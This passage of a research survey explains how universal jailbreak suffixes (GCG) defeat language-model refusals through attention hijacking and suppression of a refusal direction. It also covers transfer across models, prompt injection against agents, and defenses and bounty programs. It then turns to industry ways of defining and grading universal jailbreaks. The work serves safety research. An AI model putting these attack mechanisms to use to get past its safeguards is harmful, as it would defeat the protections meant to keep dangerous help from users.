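How often a shared suffix succeeds depends on the model and the test. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) lists results on HarmBench, a later benchmark in which a trained classifier judges the answers. On Qwen 7B, one shared GCG suffix succeeded on 73.3% of requests, nearly as many as the 79.5% for suffixes tailored to each request. On Llama 2 7B the figures were 20.0% and 34.5%. This reversed the surprising 2023 result on Llama 2, where the shared suffix succeeded on 84% of requests and the tailored ones on 56%. The success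 rates in the two tests aren't directly comparable, because HarmBench includes each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and Llama 2's contains explicit safety rules.

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, found that a suffix optimized for a single request on a single model can work on many other requests. This counts against the view that universality comes from averaging over many requests, as in the 2019 triggers and the original GCG objective. Some part of how a suffix works must carry over to other requests without that averaging.

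### Attention hijacking

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) compared suffixes that generalize well with suffixes that don't, to find out what makes the difference. They made 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, each designed for a single request, and tested them on 741 harmful requests. They defined a suffix's universality as the share of these requests on which it worked. Most suffixes scored above 2%, and the strongest scored between 20% and 60%.

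A language model keeps a vector for each token and updates it layer by layer. Attention brings information from earlier tokens into the vector of a later one. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and stopped attention from carrying information from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time. Nearly every attack failed when they blocked the path to the chat program's own markers just before the reply. Blocking the path to the opening of the answer stopped attacks only occasionally.

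The suffix uses this path to do more than produce the word "Sure". When the experimenters supplied an agreeable opening themselves and blocked the path again, more than 60% of the attacks still failed for most suffixes. They also ran the experiment in reverse, copying what attention had added at the markers in a successful attack into a failed attack on the same request, which made most of the failed attacks succeed.

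They then measured how much of the information reaching the last marker came from the suffix. Let $Y$ be the vector that attention adds to that marker's representation at some layer, and $Y_T$ the part of it that comes from a group of tokens $T$. The group's dominance is

$$D_T=\frac{\langle Y_T,\,Y\rangle}{\|Y\|^2}.$$

The dominance scores of all tokens sum to 1. GCG suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high as other text added after the same requests, including hand-written instructions to cooperate. In some layers, nearly all of the contribution came from the suffix and almost none from the harmful request. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking.

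Hijacking was stronger in more universal suffixes. Across 350 suffixes, dominance correlated with universality in the middle-to-late layers, especially layers 18 to 21, but not in the first and last layers. At layer 20 the rank correlation was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62), which leaves most of the differences between suffixes unexplained. The trend also appeared among attacks that the model refused, so hijacking is not merely a by-product of success.

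If hijacking causes the jailbreaks, weakening it should stop them. Ben-Tov and colleagues took the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's input to the markers and cut them to a tenth of their strength. They tested this on 1,500 attacks, about 60% of which had worked on each undefended model. They measured any loss in general performance with AlpacaEval, which rates answers to ordinary instructions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

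| Model | Attack success, before and after | AlpacaEval, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

The loss of at most about 2 points is small for such a large reduction. But the tests used existing suffixes, and an attacker who knew of the defense could search for new ones with it in place. All three models are also small by commercial standards.

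### The refusal direction

A second group of explanations starts from the refusal itself. Arditi and colleagues ran 13 open chat models on harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the internal vectors for each kind, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

They selected the layer and token position where this difference most strongly controlled refusal. When they removed the component along $r$ from a model's internal vectors, the model stopped refusing most harmful requests. When they added $r$, it refused harmless ones, such as a question about the benefits of yoga. Their preliminary analysis of suffixes indicated that a suffix weakens the signal along $r$ by drawing attention away from the request and toward itself. Ben-Tov and colleagues later measured a similar effect in more detail.

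Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested the idea on a much larger scale. They generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on four open models, 10,000 suffixes per model, and tried each suffix on the other 99 requests. If $a$ is the model's internal vector for a request and $a'$ its vector for the same request with the suffix attached, the suffix's "push" away from refusal is

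$$\Delta=\langle a,r\rangle-\langle a',r\rangle.$$

They fitted a statistical model that predicts success from three quantities: this push, the request's initial alignment with $r$, and the size of the shift in all other directions. With the other two held at their averages, increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and by between 21 and 37 on Qwen 2.5, Vicuna and Llama 2. Push was the strongest predictor on every model except Vicuna, where the request's initial alignment mattered more. Shifts in other directions had smaller effects, positive on two models and negative on the other two.

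Similarity in meaning between a new request and the one a suffix was made for explained less than 5% of the variation in success on any model, so suffixes don't work mainly on similar requests. Some even failed on the request they were made for and succeeded on others. This fits the finding that a suffix made for a single request can be universal, because pushing a model away from refusal helps with any request it would otherwise refuse.

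Ball and colleagues found that suffixes transferred better from Llama 3.2 to Qwen than from Qwen to Llama 3.2, which was harder to break. Push again predicted success from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, but there were too few successes in the other direction to identify any predictor.

### How far the explanations agree

Hijacking and the refusal direction seem to describe two stages of one process. The markers before the reply normally collect information about the request, including signs that it is harmful. If the suffix crowds out that information, the signal that triggers a refusal is weaker.

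Similarity between models cannot explain why transfer between Llama 3.2 and Qwen is stronger in one direction than the other, because Angell and colleagues' similarity measure gives the same value both ways, and they averaged transfer over the two directions. The similarity account is compatible with Meade and colleagues' finding of no transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. Angell and colleagues also made a jailbreak's strength on its source model a condition for transfer, and the Llama 2 suffixes were weak even on the models they were made for. Together the results suggest that transfer needs a strong suffix and a target that resembles the source, and that some targets resist anyway because their refusals are more robust.

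Some evidence complicates the suppression account. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that the refusal direction stays active in a model's middle layers during jailbreaks. The model may still represent the request as harmful in those layers and lose that signal later, at the tokens that determine how the answer begins. However, Ball and colleagues observed suppression across layers, so the disagreement may also arise because the groups studied different attacks and measured in different places. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) partly supports the suppression account. It found that a few critical tokens in a suffix acted on the internal features involved in refusal.

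The early trigger that made GPT-2 produce racist text must have worked differently, because GPT-2 had no refusals to suppress. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) proposed that such triggers carry a hidden meaning. In the model's internal space, the trigger lay close to the racist text used in the search and to similar sentences that were not used, so the model may have treated the gibberish as if it were that text. An attack can produce a bad answer by pushing a model away from refusal or by leading it toward particular content, and a GCG suffix could do both.

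This resembles the geometric account of image perturbations, in which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that many images share directions leading across a classifier's decision boundary. In both cases, one fixed change works on many inputs because the model handles those inputs in a common way. But the proofs about flat and curved boundaries don't carry over to suffixes, so they don't guarantee that universal suffixes exist. An image perturbation adds the same vector to every input, while a suffix adds the same tokens and shifts the internal vectors by an amount that depends on the request. Also, $r$ is a difference between two averages, which need not be the shortest way across a boundary.

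### Filters, random changes and attacks that adapt

The first defenses took advantage of how strange the suffixes look. Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text of $n$ tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big).$$

A typical GCG suffix has much higher perplexity than ordinary sentences, so a filter can reject inputs above some limit. Another defense, smoothing, randomly changes characters in several copies of the input, runs the model on each copy, and follows the majority of the answers. Meade and colleagues credit it to Robey and colleagues (2023), who had noticed that many attacks stop working after small changes of this kind. The changes can disable a suffix because it depends on its exact tokens, while a normal question is usually still understandable with a few typos.

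Zou and colleagues had already addressed this kind of defense. Researchers had often tried to protect image classifiers with detectors, but attackers defeated the detectors by targeting them and the classifiers together. An attacker could similarly try to defeat a perplexity filter by searching for text that is both effective and readable, which researchers had already found for attacks on text classifiers in 2020. An attacker can also use another language model to write and revise persuasive prompts, which contain no gibberish for a filter to catch and should be less affected by a few changed letters. Zou and colleagues also considered training models on the attacks themselves, but in image recognition this had reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

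Results against old suffixes are therefore weak evidence of how well a defense works. *Snare* (2026) describes an experiment in which suffixes made for three base models never worked on versions of those models with a small set of added, trained weights, which shows how easily a change to a model can disable a particular string. *AnchorRep* (2026), which presents another defense, includes a more demanding test, in which a new search is run against each defended model.

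### Results on newer models

Recent tests mostly show GCG doing worse than in 2023, with large differences between models. In *AnchorRep*, a direct search with full access to the weights succeeded on 77% of requests for a Mistral model but only 5% for Llama 3 8B. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that GCG was ineffective on both models tested. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), suffixes made for Mistral 7B had a 0% transfer rate on three generations of Google's Gemma models, up to Gemma 4 31B.

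The clearest evidence on closed models comes from the related problem of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make it take an action its user never requested. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, adapted GCG to prompt injection and checked automatically whether the agent had carried out the attacker's task. On the open model Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time, while a method in which another language model writes the injections succeeded 45.2% of the time. Attacks generalized well across tasks on the model they were made for, but those optimized on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. Jailbreaks had shown the same pattern, generalizing better across requests than across models. The experiment did not test whether optimized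 strings would overcome a refusal.

*SlotGCG* (2026), by contrast, reports that a universal attack from the GCG family, optimized on Vicuna, transferred to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro at rates similar to or higher than those of 2023. This is hard to reconcile with the failures elsewhere, though differences in the search and in the rule for judging answers could explain part of the gap. Results on closed models are also harder to interpret, because a company may have blocked known strings or placed filters around its model, and an outsider cannot tell which part of the system stopped an attack. Meade and colleagues concentrated on open models for this reason. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro now have successors, and public evidence on how optimized suffixes perform against the newer models is lacking.

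## How AI companies came to define, reward and grade universal jailbreaks, 2024 to 2026

While researchers were testing how far fixed suffixes generalize, AI companies started to use the word "universal" more loosely. In the 2023 work, a universal attack was one string that worked on many requests. Announcing a bounty program in May 2025, Anthropic (2025) described a universal jailbreak as a vulnerability that consistently gets past its model's safety measures across many topics. An attacker can adapt the wording to each request, within limits, as long as the method stays the same. But the subject matter has narrowed from AdvBench's mix of cybercrime, misinformation and threats to, usually, a single dangerous field such as chemical weapons.

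The older sense is still in use. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text gets prohibited answers to many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields.

### Why the companies care about breadth

The usual reason is that serious misuse takes many answers. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made this point in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). He contrasted a single toxic reply with a jailbreak method that keeps producing accurate, harmful information, and defined universal jailbreaks by the harmful processes they let a user carry out over many exchanges.

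Some arithmetic shows how much reliability matters. Suppose a task needs $n$ answers and a jailbreak gets each one with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of getting them all is

$$P(\text{all } n)=p^{\,n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad 0.9^{10}\approx 0.35 .$$

A method that works nine times out of ten completes a ten-question task only about a third of the time, though retrying raises that rate considerably.

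| Success on each question | All ten, one try each | All ten, up to two tries each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 6% |
| 75% | 6% | 52% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 99.9% |

The last column assumes that the attacker can tell when an answer has failed. A wrong step in a plausible answer is harder to spot than a refusal, and a person who needs the model's help may be the least able to notice it. The column also assumes that questions are independent, which real ones aren't. If a safeguard blocks one essential question every time, retrying won't help.

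This argument explains why an attacker needs many answers, but not why they should all come from one method. Ten narrow jailbreaks, one for each question, would work just as well. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker has to find only one, and anyone who obtains it can reuse it.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) presents a defense designed to stop universal jailbreaks. It uses safety classifiers, separate models that block inputs or outputs they classify as harmful. Anthropic wrote a list of allowed and disallowed content, the "constitution", and used Claude to generate example requests and answers of both kinds. It then translated and restyled the examples, partly to imitate known jailbreaks, and used them to train one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. An attacker has to get past both classifiers and the model's own refusals.

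In June 2026, the software developer Simon Willison wondered whether Anthropic had ever dealt with the suffix attacks of 2023, and he pointed to the classifiers as the relevant work (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's announcements answer his question only indirectly because they don't include a separate success rate for optimized suffixes, though Anthropic does report three rounds of testing by people.

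| Test | Effort | Universal jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, private bounty, ten questions | 183 participants, more than 3,000 hours over two months | None |
| Public demo, February 2025, eight questions | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours, more than 300,000 chats | One, and one borderline case |
| New version, announced January 2026 | More than 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | None |

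In the private test, participants could use any technique against a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for a reward of up to $15,000. To succeed, they had to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Nobody did, but the prototype was impractical because it refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

The best-known figure, a fall in the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, comes from a later, lighter version of the classifiers. Anthropic ran 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts against Claude with and without them. The classifiers required 23.7% more computing. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The 4.4% is an average over a mixed collection of prompts, so it can't show whether any one method would work on a whole class of questions.

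The public demo concerned chemical weapons and ran for a week. For the first five days, nobody got the model to answer all eight questions. Four entrants did over the last two days, and Anthropic judged that only one of them, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had used a universal jailbreak. Another entrant's case was borderline because they had fed the model parts of one answer and substantially changed the method for some questions. The remaining two did not meet the contest's criteria. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

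All four had nonetheless extracted the same eight answers. If the danger lies in collecting every answer a task requires, the three whose methods did not meet the definition were about as dangerous that week as the winner. The difference would matter later, when someone else tried to reuse the method on new questions.

Anthropic pointed out that the demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader compared each answer with the output of a model without safeguards, so participants could see whether the answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have updated them after seeing suspicious traffic.

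Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the January 2026 version, checks each answer together with the request that led to it, because an answer can look harmless on its own. This more than halved successful jailbreaks in human testing but increased compute use by 50%. To reduce the compute needed, Anthropic added a probe that monitors the model's internal activations during every conversation and passes suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier. The whole system adds about 1% to compute use and refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of use. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak.

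The same work found that jailbreaks can make a model's answers less accurate. On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, the model's score fell from 74% to as low as 32% under some jailbreaking methods. An attack that always gets a reply may still fail the ten-answer task because the replies are wrong. The loss varied by method, and Anthropic expects attackers to find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

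### What the bounties pay for and what they forbid

In May 2025, Anthropic raised its top reward to $25,000 in an invitation-only program that tested unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Later that month, it moved the participants to a new program for Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks circulating on social media or forums, if the jailbreaks concerned biological threats.

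By August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic among leading developers had a definite route for reporting jailbreaks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programs. Google said it excluded them because fixing such problems takes long-term work across disciplines, and it relies instead on feedback buttons and forms inside its products. Neither writer is a neutral observer, since Barton-Cooper had emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automatic reply, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers.

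The two companies' jailbreak programs covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons have similar terms. Anthropic's program covering cyberattacks, which it opened in mid-2026, is quite different.

| | OpenAI, weapons | Anthropic, weapons | Anthropic, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Nondisclosure agreement | Yes | Yes | No |
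| Publishing a finding | Only with consent; the agreement covers prompts, answers, findings and messages | Only with consent, even after a fix | Allowed once the researcher and Anthropic agree on timing |
| Telling other affected companies | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed |
| Payment | Yes | Yes | No |

Secrecy is easy to justify while a jailbreak still works, especially one that produces weapons advice, but harder to justify after the company has fixed the problem or when the same method works on a competitor's model. Nondisclosure agreements have also spread in bug bounties for ordinary software. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign one, especially when they may not get paid. As a compromise, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping prompts and harmful outputs confidential but letting researchers notify governments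 and other developers, and describe their work in general terms after a fix.

### Tests by outsiders

The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks against the defenses of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Davies reported in December 2025 that the institute had broken every system it had tested.

For *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four models from several companies in July 2026. The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one domain. Anthropic's contests were much stricter, because by the arithmetic above, a method right at that threshold would get ten out of ten answers in a single pass only 6% of the time.

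They collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into complete attacks. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and experts put together another 500.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
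| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The costs for Claude and GPT are statistical lower bounds. FAR.AI's public summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives them as a single figure. Jailbreaks of this type may exist but cost more than that to find, or there may be none. All the costs apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

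Most of the random jailbreaks that qualified were universal in only one domain, while the expert-guided ones more often covered three or more. The summary says the $58 attack on Grok drew out harmful information in every domain tested, but under Timm and colleagues' definition, $58 buys a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. Even the expert-guided attacks included none that was universal in biology for Grok 4.5, compared with ten for its predecessor, Grok 4.3.

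The attacks also don't include any search that adapts to its target, such as GCG, the method that made universal jailbreaks famous. This omission matters most for the two models that scored zero. Days after the leaderboard appeared, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. The leaderboard is better evidence about Grok and Gemini, since largely public techniques that took little effort were enough to break them.

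### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the difference between a universal and a narrow jailbreak became an issue for the US government. On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one model: Mythos 5, for a few trusted partners in cyber defense, and Fable 5, with stronger safeguards, for everyone else. Amazon researchers then reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. On June 12 the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everybody.

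Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said that no tester had found a universal one. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that recalling models because of them would stop nearly all new releases. According to CNAS, the administration described the source of the report as a "highly credible trusted partner" and issued the order after Anthropic neither fixed the jailbreak at once nor disabled the model. Anthropic says the letter it received gave no technical details, which makes the government's reasoning hard to assess.

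Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller description on June 30, the day the government lifted the controls. Several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do that too. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also raises more false alarms in ordinary coding work. Users regained access on July 1.

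The same account sorts jailbreaks into three groups. A minor jailbreak unblocks only requests that the classifiers block as a precaution, a narrow harmful one unblocks a specific dangerous behavior, and a universal one unblocks a whole class of them. Anthropic placed all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then in the minor group. The exploit code makes that placement debatable, because Anthropic's later post on Fable 5's safeguards listed exploit development as a high-risk activity that the classifiers should block, not one they block only as a precaution. Anthropic's better argument is that the code gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, but that concerns how much the jailbreak added, not how broad it was.

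### From a label to a severity scale

The draft severity scale in that later post separates the two. Anthropic developed it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and it covers only cyberattacks. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth, or universality:** how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack it works on.
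- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The total gives a provisional level from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the level but not lower it. For example, they might raise it if a narrow or unreliable technique had uncovered a new critical flaw in widely used software.

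A score of zero for capability gain is enough to put a jailbreak at CJS-0, however universal it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have scored high if it had let a model find the flaw before any other tool could, but it would score zero now because every scanner detects the flaw. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would also score at or near zero. Oddly, one company's weak safeguards could lower the severity rating of a jailbreak of another company's model, if attackers can already get the same help from the weaker system.

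A few days before the controls ended, CNAS had proposed a different set of axes. CNAS kept universality, the danger of what a jailbreak unlocks and how widely the technique can spread. It added depth, which is whether the jailbreak works for one exchange, a long conversation or an AI agent's extended work. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for depth, which would matter for attacks with many steps.

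In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system. The system rates jailbreaks by the capability gained, their scope and how easy they are to deploy, according to Ferreira (2026) in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Ferreira compares it to CVSS, the scoring system security teams use for software flaws.

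### Who decides what counts

Critics object that the companies wrote the definition and also apply it to themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a motive to play down successful attacks because they like to advertise how well their models withstood testing. In the companies' bounty programs for weapons-related jailbreaks, participants never see the rubrics used to grade their submissions. There is also no shared definition yet to check the grades against. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* listed a standard definition of "universal jailbreak" among the things Anthropic and its partners were still trying to agree on.

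Anthropic can answer that outsiders did much of the testing. Before Fable 5's release, the US government, the UK institute and several private organizations joined Anthropic's teams in attacking the safeguards for thousands of hours. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 even with a looser threshold that Anthropic hadn't chosen, so a demanding definition can't fully explain the model's good results. Anthropic has also published its draft scale and asked for criticism, whereas outsiders can't review the secret rubrics.

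The reply is less convincing about the harm that narrow jailbreaks can do. Anthropic rates them as typically low to moderate in severity, because an attacker can do only so much with one behavior. That reasoning fits weapons that take many steps to build, which the companies had in mind when they adopted the definition, but it fits cyberattacks less well, since a single new flaw in widely used software could do great damage. The draft allows for such cases by letting assessors raise a narrow jailbreak's level, but the decision to do so could still rest with the company whose model failed.

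Both sets of critics want someone else to make that decision. CNAS wants two US agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, to reproduce each reported jailbreak and judge its severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave prefer an independent clearinghouse, modeled on the one that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. The new clearinghouse would grade jailbreaks by a common rubric, notify every affected company at the same time, and publish how long each took to fix the problem.
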